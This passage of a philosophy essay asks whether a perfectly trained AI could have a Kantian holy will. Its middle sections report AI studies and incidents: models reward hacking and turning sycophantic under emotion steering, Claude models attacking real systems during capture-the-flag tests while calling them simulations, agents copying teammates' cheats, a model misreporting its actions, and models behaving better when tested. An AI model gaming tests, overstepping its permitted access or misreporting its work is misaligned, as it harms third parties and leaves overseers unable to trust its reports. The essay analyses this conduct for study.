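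This condition also separates the holy being from agents that are merely unable to do anything else. Suppose a hypnotist has made a man unable to do anything with a deposit except give it to the heirs, and the heirs then learn that the money was stolen from a hospital. There is now good reason to give it to the hospital, and a holy being that knew this would do so. The hypnotised man would still give it to the heirs. Neither can keep the money, but only the holy being's action depends on what it has reason to do, and in this respect the hypnotised man is like the river.

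Some philosophers reject the asymmetry because they think blame does not require alternatives either. Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969) describes someone who decides on his own to do something, unaware that another person would have made him do it if he had wavered. He could not have done otherwise, but he seems responsible because the other person never intervened. If Frankfurt is right, Wolf is wrong that blame requires alternatives, but this does not affect her claim that praise can be deserved without them.

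The opposite criticism, that praise and blame both require alternatives, is a more serious threat to the claim that a holy being deserves praise. Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, argues that responsibility for praiseworthy actions cannot generally require that the agent could have acted otherwise. Mayr defends only a restricted version of the asymmetry between praise and blame, but this is enough to reject a general rule that would deny a holy being praise merely because it cannot do wrong.

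Kant says that all respect for a person is really respect for the law of which the person gives us an example, such as the law of uprightness (4:401n). When we respect the woman in debt, we respect the honesty she practices, which her struggle lets us see. A holy being puts the same law into practice, so its conduct also gives us something to respect, even if its inability to go wrong makes it a poor model for people who can.

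*Freedom and Reason*, a paper about Wolf's work, raises the further question of whether a free agent must be the ultimate source of what he does. Wolf answers no. She thinks it is enough for good reasons to determine what he does, and she wonders why anyone would *want* the ability to act for reasons other than Goodness and Truth. Kant can agree that nobody needs an ability to do wrong, but he cannot accept that an action is free if earlier natural events fully determine it. He says such freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that also moves by itself once wound up (5:97).

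The maker of a finite holy being might seem to deserve the credit for everything that being does. God does not face this problem, because nobody made God.

### Beings made to be good

The problem has an older form in the debate about why God allows evil. A traditional answer is that God gave people free will, and that its value outweighs the harm they do with it. J. L. Mackie attacked this answer in "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955). He argued that since people sometimes freely choose the good, it is possible for them to do so on every occasion. God therefore did not have to choose between making innocent automata and making free beings who sometimes do wrong. Mackie concluded that a God who was both omnipotent and perfectly good would have made people who always freely do right.

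In *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974), Alvin Plantinga agrees that a world in which everyone always freely does right is possible, but he denies that God could have *brought it about*. For Plantinga, a person is free with respect to an action only if no earlier conditions and causal laws determine whether she performs it. God therefore cannot cause her to freely do right, so whether such a world comes about depends partly on the people in it.

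Plantinga illustrates this with Curley Smith, a corrupt mayor who has accepted a bribe. Suppose Curley would also have accepted a smaller one. A world in which he freely refuses the smaller bribe is still possible, but God could not have created it. If God had arranged for the smaller offer and left Curley free, Curley would have accepted it. If God had made him refuse, his refusal would not have been free.

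Perhaps every person God could have created would have done wrong at least once in any circumstances that left the person free. Plantinga calls this condition transworld depravity. He claims only that it is possible that everyone has it, which is enough to answer the charge that God and evil are logically incompatible. If it is possible that everyone would have gone wrong, then it is possible that even an omnipotent God could not have created a world with moral good and no moral evil.

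Mackie replied in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) by asking how, before any people existed, there could be facts about what they would freely do that an omnipotent being had to accept. He also held that an action can be free if it flows from the agent's own character, even when that character has causes. Plantinga finds this implausible. He compares it to saying that jail does not limit a prisoner's freedom, because he could come and go as he pleased if he were not in jail.

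Neither Mackie nor Plantinga is describing a finite holy being. Mackie's people never in fact do wrong, whereas a holy being *cannot* adopt a wrong maxim. For Plantinga, a creature that could not do wrong would lack what he values and calls significant freedom. But many theists hold that God cannot do wrong either, which means that God also lacks this freedom. Wes Morriston presses this point in "What's So Good About Moral Freedom?" (2000). If moral goodness requires the freedom to do wrong, it is hard to see how God can be morally good, and if God can be morally good without that freedom, it is unclear why creatures should need it.

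Plantinga could answer that God's goodness comes from God's own nature, while a creature's would come from its maker. This is reasonable, but it changes the subject from what the creature can do to where its character came from. Wolf would praise a creature that returned a deposit because it clearly understood what is good, even if its maker gave it that understanding. She would not praise a creature whose maker, like the hypnotist, had only fixed its behaviour. Plantinga would praise neither creature if its maker had determined what it did.

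Kant agrees with Mackie that a being can be free although it will certainly do right, and he would say the same even of a being that cannot do wrong. But he shares Plantinga's worry that we would not be free if God caused our actions. If God determined human actions as a craftsman determines the movements of a machine, Kant says, a human being would be a "thinking automaton" and would be deceived about its own spontaneity (5:101). He tries to avoid this by saying that God creates us as things in themselves and not as appearances, so God is not the cause of what we do in the world of sense (5:102). This argument works only if we accept that distinction.

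In the *Religion*, Kant argues that human beings must make themselves morally good or evil, because otherwise their moral character could not be imputed to them (6:44). Saying that a human being was created good can mean only that he was created *for* the good, with a good original predisposition. He is not yet good, and becoming good depends on taking up that predisposition into his maxims.

It is hard to see how a finite holy being could be the author of its own good character, as this requirement demands, when it could never have had any other. Kant's account of freedom allows this, because he does not define freedom by the ability to choose wrongly, but he never explains how a created being could do it. If the requirement applies to all created beings, a maker can supply a good predisposition, perhaps a very strong one, but not a good will.

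## Whether training could remove every competing inclination

The developers of a perfectly trained AI might try only to remove whatever in it conflicts with what morality requires, which is a lesser goal than giving it a good will. On a literal reading of Kant, there may be nothing to remove, because inclinations arise from feeling and need, and an AI that has neither has no inclinations.

But an AI without feelings can still misbehave in ways that look a lot like giving in to temptation. It may continue a task after reaching a limit, game the score its developers use to judge it, or tell users what they want to hear.

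### Are trained tendencies inclinations?

Kant's definitions give reasons both for and against saying that an AI model has inclinations. He defines the faculty of desire as a being's power to bring things about by representing them (6:211), and this definition does not mention feeling. A coding model that represents a passed test, and then writes whatever code will produce one, comes fairly close to meeting it. But Kant then says that desire in the narrow sense is caused by pleasure, and that an inclination is a habitual desire of this kind (6:212). If pleasure does not cause the model's effort to pass the test, the model has no inclination to pass it.

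The case for calling a trained tendency an inclination anyway rests on what inclinations do. They supply motives that do not come from the moral law and sometimes conflict with it. They also corrupt judgment. Kant says that needs and inclinations give us a propensity to argue against duty's strict laws, to doubt that these laws are valid, and to make them fit our wishes (4:405). If a trained tendency does all of this, its origin seems a poor reason not to call it an inclination.

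One argument against counting a model's tendencies as inclinations is that a need gives its owner a stake in the outcome. The woman in debt gives up money she needs when she returns the deposit, but a model that stops chasing a score loses nothing, as far as anyone knows. On this view, the model's tendency is like the pull of a car with a badly aligned wheel, which the driver has to keep correcting even though the car has no desire to turn.

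Whether a tendency is felt, as an inclination is, matters for merit but not for duty. An agent has duties if its own constitution does not guarantee that it will follow the moral law (4:413), and a tendency can remove that guarantee even if the agent does not feel it. But the obstacles that count towards merit come from sensibility, so an agent would earn no merit by overcoming a tendency it does not feel. The neutral term *competing tendency* covers any lasting disposition that pulls against what morality requires, whether or not the agent feels it. A perfectly trained AI must have no competing tendencies, whatever the right view of its feelings.

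### Emotion-like states in a language model

Language models may have something closer to feeling than a car does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave a characteristic pattern for each one, such as "desperate" or "calm".

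The patterns appear where one would expect. When a user reports taking a larger and more dangerous dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern strengthens and the "calm" pattern weakens, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the same research.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened a pattern while the model worked, which they call steering. They used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest program could pass. The model could admit this or reward hack, which means getting a good score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. It cheated about 5% of the time when they steered against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered towards it with equal strength. Strengthening "calm" had the opposite effect, reducing cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

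Changing an emotion-like state can change how often a model misbehaves, which strengthens the case for saying it has inclinations. The model's written reasoning sometimes stayed calm even when the "desperate" pattern was making the model more likely to cheat, much as a person may not notice what is motivating her.

It does not follow that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that what they call "functional emotions" do not imply any subjective experience. Stanford's Luo Lab, commenting on the work, considers it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in biological brains. The patterns also track whichever emotion matters to the current passage, including that of a character in a story, and the researchers found no persistent activity that would amount to a lasting mood. The patterns can still be called inclinations, which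 are habitual, because a habit need not be active all the time. A man can be habitually irritable without being angry all day.

No pattern was simply good or bad, which is awkward for developers. Calm reduced cheating, but steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more ready to agree with a user who is wrong. Steering away from them made it harsher. In one test, a user claimed to paint events before they happened. The unsteered model suggested coincidence and proposed sealing a dated painting with a witness. When steered towards "loving", it replied, "you might be painting with extraordinary intuition." Kant's kindly man has a similar problem, since his sympathy can lead him to act well or badly.

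### Pursuing a task past its limits

Steering interferes with a model from outside, so someone might object that the behavior it produces doesn't prove the model already had a competing inclination. Evidence from unsteered models is therefore stronger.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

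In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. It looked for phone numbers and cryptocurrency to register an account, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

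In its written reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic doubts that this was an honest mistake. When researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly drew that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment it committed to the plan, adding signs that the target was real. The model then wrote much more often that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

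This is close to what Kant describes at 4:405. At one point the model reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and would not be okay, but then talked itself into being fairly confident that this was not the real PyPI. It accepted the rule but argued that the rule didn't apply to its case. In later tests, models also reinterpreted the rule, for example by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry isn't really "attacking" the registry.

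The model's inclination to pursue the task also seemed to return quickly after a correction. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When three of its own steps came between the reminder and the decision, it stopped in only 40%.

Other incidents are harder to describe in terms of desire. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The command to quit failed, and the model tried to give up seven more times during a run in which it broke into somebody else's machine. An internal research model also attacked outsiders after its target shut down. When researchers replayed that run and offered the model a way to end the task without penalty, it accepted every time within four steps of losing the target. Ambitious people don't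 usually quit so readily, so the trouble with at least these two models may have been more the lack of an accepted way to stop than a determination to reach the target.

### Cheating in company

A model can also seem free of a tendency until its surroundings change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by writing code that the instructions forbade, but an honest agent could report the test as faulty or submit correct code that failed it.

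When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw in it that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected by the reviewer.

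The agents may not have wanted to cheat all along. A teammate's cheat also shows *how* to pass a test that every correct program fails, so some of the solitary agents may have been honest only because they had not thought of a method. But when Vaid told solitary agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it.

Models differed a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so its honesty is unlikely to be due to an inability to cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

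News reports about another OpenAI model describe similar misconduct, though they are weaker evidence than experiments with a published design. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the company had hoped the model would be much better at handling tasks without human help. An agent that works alone for longer has more chances to run into a limit, so competing tendencies may matter more as models improve, even if the tendencies themselves get no stronger.

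### What training can change

No current model is perfectly trained, but training makes a difference. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. This time, the models that called their surroundings simulated were also correct.

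Anthropic attributes part of the difference to a choice it made in training Mythos 5. It had prepared exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made models lazy. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, and released the version without them, which its employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. When researchers later trained another copy with more of these exercises, it scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

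The worry about laziness was reasonable, even if it proved mistaken, because the persistence that carries a model past a forbidden boundary also gets it through a difficult but legitimate job. Persistence competes with morality only in some situations, as love of honour does in people. Removing it completely would make a model very safe, but the model would do nothing. The developer wants persistence that gives way at the right moments, and training could achieve this in two ways. It could shape the persistence so that it never inclines the model to cross a limit, or it could leave the persistence as it was and add a stronger tendency to stop. An AI trained the second way would resemble a person who always overcomes her inclinations, which Kant counts as virtue and not as holiness. The two kinds of AI would behave identically in most tests, but the second would not be perfectly trained, because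 its persistence would still incline it to cross limits.

Developers also need good conduct to extend to situations they did not train for. In June 2026, Del Pinal and colleagues compared constitutions, which are written statements of principle that guide a model's training. Besides the Kantian one, they used a consequentialist constitution, one based on virtue ethics, and one that made the AI subordinate to human authority. For each constitution, they trained a model on 1,000 examples, half about being helpful and half about safety. In some versions, the safety examples were all about harassment or all about illegal acts.

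Even this narrow training made the models safer in general, including on kinds of harm that researchers had filtered out of the examples. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove whole tendencies rather than individual misdeeds. But the constitutions that did best after broad training were not always the ones that did best after narrow training, so a model's performance on familiar cases did not reliably predict how well its training would carry over to new ones. The models were also small, and making them safer falls far short of removing every tendency to do harm.

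Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) addresses the same problem. It distinguishes guiding a model by clear rules and decision procedures from cultivating good judgment and sound values that the model applies in context. It grants that rules are more transparent in advance, but Anthropic generally prefers judgment and hopes that Claude will come to hold the values as its own. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to cope with new situations, models need to understand *why* Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways, not just mechanically follow specific rules.

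Kant would agree with some of this, since he also thinks conduct is reliable only when the agent acts on a principle it understands. But the constitution is not written for a holy will. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that the constitution also contains hard constraints, a ranking of priorities, and a distinction between strong and weak duties. Anthropic would not need hard constraints if it were certain that good values would always be enough.

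### From reliable to incapable

Suppose that training goes much better than it has so far, and an AI returns a million deposits in a row. This would be impressive, but it would show less than it may seem to.

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the AI fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials with no failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often ask which value of *p* would make such a record a one-in-twenty event:

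1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After a million trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million. If the AI performs a billion actions a day, that bound allows up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower it to one failure a day, developers would need three billion trials without a failure. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the trials cannot establish that.

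The bound is quite loose for smaller tests. If Vaid's 84 cases with Claude Opus 5.5 were independent, they would be compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the AI will face later. Vaid shows how this assumption can fail. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and Vaid had planted one agent that cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on one problem reached 30% within a few rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Someone who had seen only the second problem might have put the cheating rate below one in a thousand. Even there, the bound would not strictly apply, because agents who read each other's work are not independent. In Anthropic's tests of whether models break out of a closed computing environment, Mythos 5.1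 never tried to escape, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the rebuilt capture-the-flag runs. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also behave better in tests than elsewhere.

Even if developers learned that the true failure rate was exactly zero, they would not have shown that failure is impossible. An infinitely sharp dart thrown at a board has zero probability of hitting any particular point, but it has to hit one. A failure rate also covers only the situations an agent actually meets, and to show that the agent *cannot* fail, developers would have to rule out failure in every situation it could meet.

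A holy will does right by necessity, which no failure rate can measure. Developers might instead try to prove something about the AI's program, such as that no possible input would make it keep a deposit, and a proof could in principle establish what testing cannot. But proving that an AI never does wrong would require a precise definition of wrongdoing, which is much harder to give than a definition of returning a deposit. A proof that certain outputs never occur also would not explain why they never occur, and even a time-locked vault has that sort of necessity.

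An AI's good conduct also depends on its developers not retraining it to behave worse. In a simplified simulation of another attack, none of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked the target, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Whether this counts against the ordinary models depends on whether a retrained model is still the same agent. If retraining creates a new agent, the original may have been as firm as anyone could ask. If the same agent survives, as a person survives a head injury that changes her character, then its own nature never guaranteed its good conduct. Kant's definitions do not settle the question, because he had no reason to consider a mind that other people could edit.

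### Errors without temptation

An AI that had lost every competing tendency could still do wrong, because it could be mistaken about what it is permitted to do. The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to this among the cases Anthropic describes. The model was looking for a fictional company's chat application and found a real company with nearly the same name. Unlike Mythos 5, it recognised that the company was real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account.

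The model's behavior depended heavily on what it believed was permitted. In replays, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. That rate hardly changed when researchers added evidence that the business had existed for years, but it fell to about 23% when they added a notice that access was not permitted, and almost all of the remaining actions were read-only. An explicit prohibition in the instructions stopped these actions completely.

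This is still not a pure case. The model had failed at its task for about 1,800 steps, so the assumption was convenient. In replays, its reasoning questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it admitted every time that nobody had. Anthropic considers its behaviour reckless. The model resembles the executor who missed a bookkeeping entry because she was not looking carefully.

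Some of Vaid's agents may also have been partly mistaken about what was allowed. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, while those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. So the agents seem to have taken acceptance partly as permission. This can't fully explain the cheating, because every agent's instructions forbade it and many agents copied cheats that they knew the system had rejected.

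A purer case would be an AI that makes the same kind of mistake as the executor with the bad theory of ownership. It checks its facts carefully and has no tendency to favour the bank, but it has honestly concluded that a deposit belongs to the bank if nobody claims it for a year.

On the thin account of obligation, this AI breaches a duty to the heirs without being tempted to, provided that it has a will. To put an AI beyond duty, training would therefore have to remove every competing tendency and also make the AI incapable of misjudging what morality requires.

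Mistakes about what is right are also harder to detect than cheating. To count the failures in a million trials, the scorers have to know the right answer in each one. If they share the AI's mistaken view of unclaimed deposits, the AI will pass every trial.

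## Whether a flawless AI would have a holy will or no will at all

If the developers succeed completely, the AI that manages accounts will have no competing tendencies, never misjudge what honesty requires, and return every deposit it holds. Its conduct would be indistinguishable from that of a finite holy being, so the question is what produces that conduct.

Removing a being's inclinations would leave a holy will only if the being already had a will. Dieter Schönecker's chapter in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker 2022) helps to explain why. On his reading of Kant, every human being, even a scoundrel, has a noumenally good will, which is pure practical reason and as such wills the good. In a person who acts well against her inclinations it becomes a practically good will, and in a being with no contrary inclinations it is a holy will. If we could remove all of a scoundrel's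 inclinations, nothing would stand in the way of the good will he already has. Removing every fault from a thermostat would make it work better but would not give it a will.

### What an artificial holy will would need

Kant's definitions set three conditions that good conduct does not satisfy by itself:

1. The AI must represent the moral law, and not merely behave in conformity with it (4:412).
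2. The representation of the law must be enough to move the AI, without help from any other incentive (4:414).
3. The AI must be incapable of adopting a contrary maxim, and this incapacity must come from its own nature (4:414, 5:32).

A machine can contain a rule without representing a law. A payment program may include an instruction to release an account to the heirs when the owner dies. The instruction causes the payment much as the pins on a music box cause the tune. Sanwoolu marks this difference with a classification from the philosopher James Moor. Some machines merely have ethical effects, and others have safety built into their design. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to guide its actions, and a full ethical agent can also make ethical judgments and justify them. Sanwoolu holds that only the full ethical agent fits Kant's theory.

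The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kant's moral philosophy suggests a further requirement, that the agent see itself as bound by standards it imposes on itself. A holy being cannot be bound in the sense of being constrained. But Kant argues that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, independently of alien influences (4:448), and this should hold for a holy being too. An AI that regarded honesty only as the bank's policy would not meet this requirement, however faithfully it followed the policy.

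An intelligent being is not necessarily moved by the moral law. In a note to the *Religion*, Kant imagines the most rational being in the world, which reasons superbly about how to get the greatest sum of what it wants. It may still never suspect that a moral law exists that commands absolutely (6:26n). Kant adds that if this law were not given within us, no amount of clever reasoning would produce it.

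A language model differs from Kant's reasoner because its training text includes many descriptions of the moral law, including Kant's own. But someone can know a great deal about a law without being moved by it. An anthropologist may learn every food taboo of the people she studies and follow them all at dinner because she hopes to be invited again. An AI might similarly use the moral law as a guide to what its developers will approve of.

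Perfect training rules out an AI that returns deposits only to please its developers. Such an AI would keep the deposits if the developers came to approve of theft, so it would have a tendency to do wrong. Perfect training also rules out any other motive that could conflict with the moral law. It does not rule out a fixed liking for paying heirs or a mechanism with no motive at all, so these are the real alternatives to a holy will as explanations of flawless conduct.

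The third condition excludes good conduct that depends on a restraint. If a filter blocks every transfer from a dead client's account to the bank, theft is impossible, but because of the filter rather than the AI's will. Trained dispositions are a harder case. No separate AI exists behind the parameters for them to restrain, so what the parameters make impossible is impossible for the AI itself. Whether this necessity is the AI's own depends on how much one thinks it matters that the AI was made.

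### The case for the machine

*Impassive Serf* (Zilber and Zilber, 2025), a Russian study of AI and Kantian agency, begins with the hypothesis that AI might escape the limits human nature places on morality. An AI has no body and therefore no temptations, so it does not need commands of duty. It may also apply general principles more consistently than people do, at least where the criteria are clear. If an autonomous combat drone fires on its own side, it has misidentified a target. Nobody will suspect it of settling a personal score, because it has no self-love to mislead it.

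A machine also seems suited to part of Kant's test for maxims. Schönecker denies that computers have practical reason, but he thinks a computer could run a universalization test if Kant means a formal contradiction. A program might work out that if everyone denied holding deposits that nobody can prove, there would soon be no deposits.

The harder task is to formulate the maxim. Sanwoolu illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong. It is not wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment, but it is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. An agent cannot use a test that starts from a finished maxim to decide which of these facts the maxim should include.

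Sanwoolu answers that Kant leaves this task to practical judgment, and she follows recent work by Sabina Vaccarino Bremner and Nicholas Dunn on how it operates. Suppose someone has promised to give Toby $5,000. They start with the maxim of keeping their promises, but then notice that they made this one under duress. This leads them to revise the maxim and ask whether everyone could act on a maxim of breaking promises made under duress. Judgment therefore works both from the rule to the case and from the case back to the rule.

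Sanwoolu thinks transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, have a functional equivalent of this ability. A transformer relates each word in a passage to the others and gives more weight to those that matter for its meaning. This lets it distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". She compares this with judgment, which places a particular under the right universal.

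She also tested Google's Gemini with the case of a man called Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini formulated his maxim as using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected it as a universal law. When she asked for other possible maxims, it produced one in which Harry could not afford a better oven and another in which he would use this one once while working towards something more sustainable. It rated the second as more likely to pass.

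Gemini clearly took the circumstances into account, but it rejected the original maxim because of the environmental damage that would follow. A Kantian would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills. Sanwoolu concedes this and describes the result as a simulation of moral sensitivity. The exchange dates from 2024, and a current model would presumably follow Kantian reasoning more closely.

Even a better answer would not show how Gemini itself would act, because it was judging Harry. For Kant, practical judgment determines what the judge herself will do. A system might analyse Harry's oven perfectly but manage its own accounts by an entirely different process. The analogy holds for an AI only to the extent that its moral reasoning determines its conduct, and shortly before carrying out an attack, Claude Mythos 5 admitted that the attack would be wrong.

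Sanwoolu still denies that any of this makes AI a moral agent. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she says that inferring moral agency from humanlike behaviour is "so far stretched", because humans have features that AI systems lack. Her work makes one part of the case for an artificial holy will more plausible, but a defender would have to supply the other parts.

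The defender can at least say that having a maker does not by itself rule out a holy will. The good angels of Christian tradition owe their natures to God, and any created will that was holy would owe its holiness to its maker.

### Does the machine even act?

Bojanowski makes the best case he can for AI holiness and then rejects it, according to an undated abstract of his paper published by the European Consortium for Political Research, which offered the full text only to conference participants. He calls deep learning systems "shmoral agents", with a kind of ersatz morality. In his view, an AI lacks the awareness of the moral law that even a wrongdoer has. It works with statistical patterns that serve as proxies for moral considerations, and like Pavlov's dog it has been conditioned to do what *we* regard as universally right.

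This is why Bojanowski denies that such a system can act even in accordance with duty, as Kant's shopkeeper does. Schönecker disagrees, and allows that a computer can act according to duty, "as it were", though never from duty. Zilber and Zilber are closer to Bojanowski. They find it problematic to attribute even outwardly lawful conduct to artificial agents, because in Kant's system such conduct presupposes consciousness and interests.

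Kant's definition of legality supports Bojanowski, because it concerns the agreement of an *action* with the law, whatever the incentive (6:219). The shopkeeper's incentive does not affect the legality of his action, but he does act on a maxim. If I have promised to water my neighbour's garden and it rains, the garden gets watered, but the rain has not kept my promise. So a machine without a will cannot act in accordance with duty. But this conclusion assumes that the machine has no will, so it cannot be used to prove that.

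The proof would have to come from what Bojanowski says about conditioning and statistics, but conditioning alone proves little. Sanwoolu describes a child who tells the truth because her parents do, without yet understanding why honesty matters. Kant says that virtue can and must be taught (6:477). Many honest adults must have begun by imitating someone, and we do not conclude from this that their honesty is still a conditioned reflex. That depends on whether they came to understand what they were doing.

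The word "statistical" doesn't settle the question either. A neurologist could describe the tempted woman's decision as a pattern of firing cells without mentioning the heirs, but the heirs could still have played a part in her decision. We also need to know whether a representation of the heirs' right helps to explain the payment. The study of emotion patterns in Claude found that changing an internal pattern changed how often the model cheated. Researchers could similarly look for a pattern in an AI that represents rightful ownership, then suppress it. If the AI still paid the heirs, its representation of ownership would not be contributing to the payments, and Bojanowski would be right about this machine. If the payments stopped, the representation would have been helping to cause them, though it might still be only a proxy for a moral idea.

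His objection therefore concerns how particular systems work, which fits his decision to leave artificial general intelligence aside. It may apply to every existing AI but not to some later one.

Zilber and Zilber offer a more general version, based on Kant's distinction between understanding, which applies rules, and reason, which looks for the principles that unify them. They argue that AI does not develop its own principles and so has at most something like understanding. They also deny that it has mental representations, and therefore intentions. Whether an AI develops its own principles again depends on the system. If it examined the bank's rules, found that two of them conflicted, and rejected one in favour of a more general principle it had worked out itself, it would be doing at least part of what Kant assigns to reason. The claim about mental representations would exclude every AI,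 but they give little argument for it.

Zilber and Zilber also cite "Why Individuality Matters" (2016), by the French philosopher Stéphane Chauvier, for the idea that a robot without self-consciousness resembles an "apathetic saint". It has no self and therefore no selfish interests, so it never departs from what its moral calculations recommend. Zilber and Zilber add that the robot has no conscience. It cannot feel guilty about its mistakes, or justify or excuse what it has done.

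Much of this would be compatible with holiness, since a holy being has nothing to feel guilty about and needs no excuses. But it must be able to say, at least to itself, why the heirs should have the money, because it acts for that reason. A language model can produce an excellent justification on request, but the apathetic saint's justification would also have to be what led it to pay. Otherwise, the saint would be calm because there is no one there to be disturbed.

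### Would it have to feel anything?

Schönecker's main argument does not depend on how a computer is programmed. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Beings that can be tempted experience the moral law as necessitation, through the feeling of respect.
2. Their reason tells them *what* the law requires, but they recognise that it binds them only through this feeling.
3. Computers have no feelings, and so they have no respect for the law.
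4. Computers therefore cannot understand the categorical imperative, and they have no practical reason.

Schönecker supports the third step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Schönecker infers that feelings are more than physical or functional facts. He says that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

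This inference goes further than the thought experiment allows. If Jackson is right, Mary could know every physical fact about a person without knowing what that person feels. She could likewise know every physical fact about a computer without knowing whether it feels anything, so finding no feeling among those facts would not be evidence that it feels nothing. Schönecker himself grants that a mind could possibly arise in a computer, if minds arose from unconscious matter in the first place. He thinks this very unlikely because even a single living cell is extremely complex, whereas he sees a computer as a primitive object, with no more reason to attribute a mind to it than to a sewing machine. The comparison understates the complexity of systems whose own developers need experiments to find out why they behave as they do. But a complex system need not have feelings, and he may well be right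 that these have none.

The main difficulty with the argument is that its second step is about beings that can be tempted. God cannot feel respect for the law (5:76), yet nobody concludes that God lacks practical reason. Schönecker raises this problem himself and asks whether holy beings must then be moral machines. He answers that holy beings have a will and computers do not, because willing is always directed at something and a computer's states are not really about anything. He notes that this is highly disputed and finds it hard to say how a holy will acts for the sake of the law without moral feelings.

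So a lack of feeling does not, by itself, prevent an AI from having a holy will, but a lack of any states about the heirs and their money would. The question is again whether the AI represents anything. Perhaps surprisingly, Schönecker suspects that a computer could think without any "I" that does the thinking, if thinking is only combining contents and a control unit can combine them.

The argument has more force against an AI that falls short of holiness. In the same volume, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker argue that if robots can disagree with practical reason, the moral law must have some way of affecting them. Kant names four feelings through which it affects human beings: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself (6:399). An AI that can misjudge what honesty requires would apparently need something like these feelings to recognise its duty as binding.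 A holy AI would not, so in this one respect an AI might more easily be holy than dutiful.

### The maker's hand

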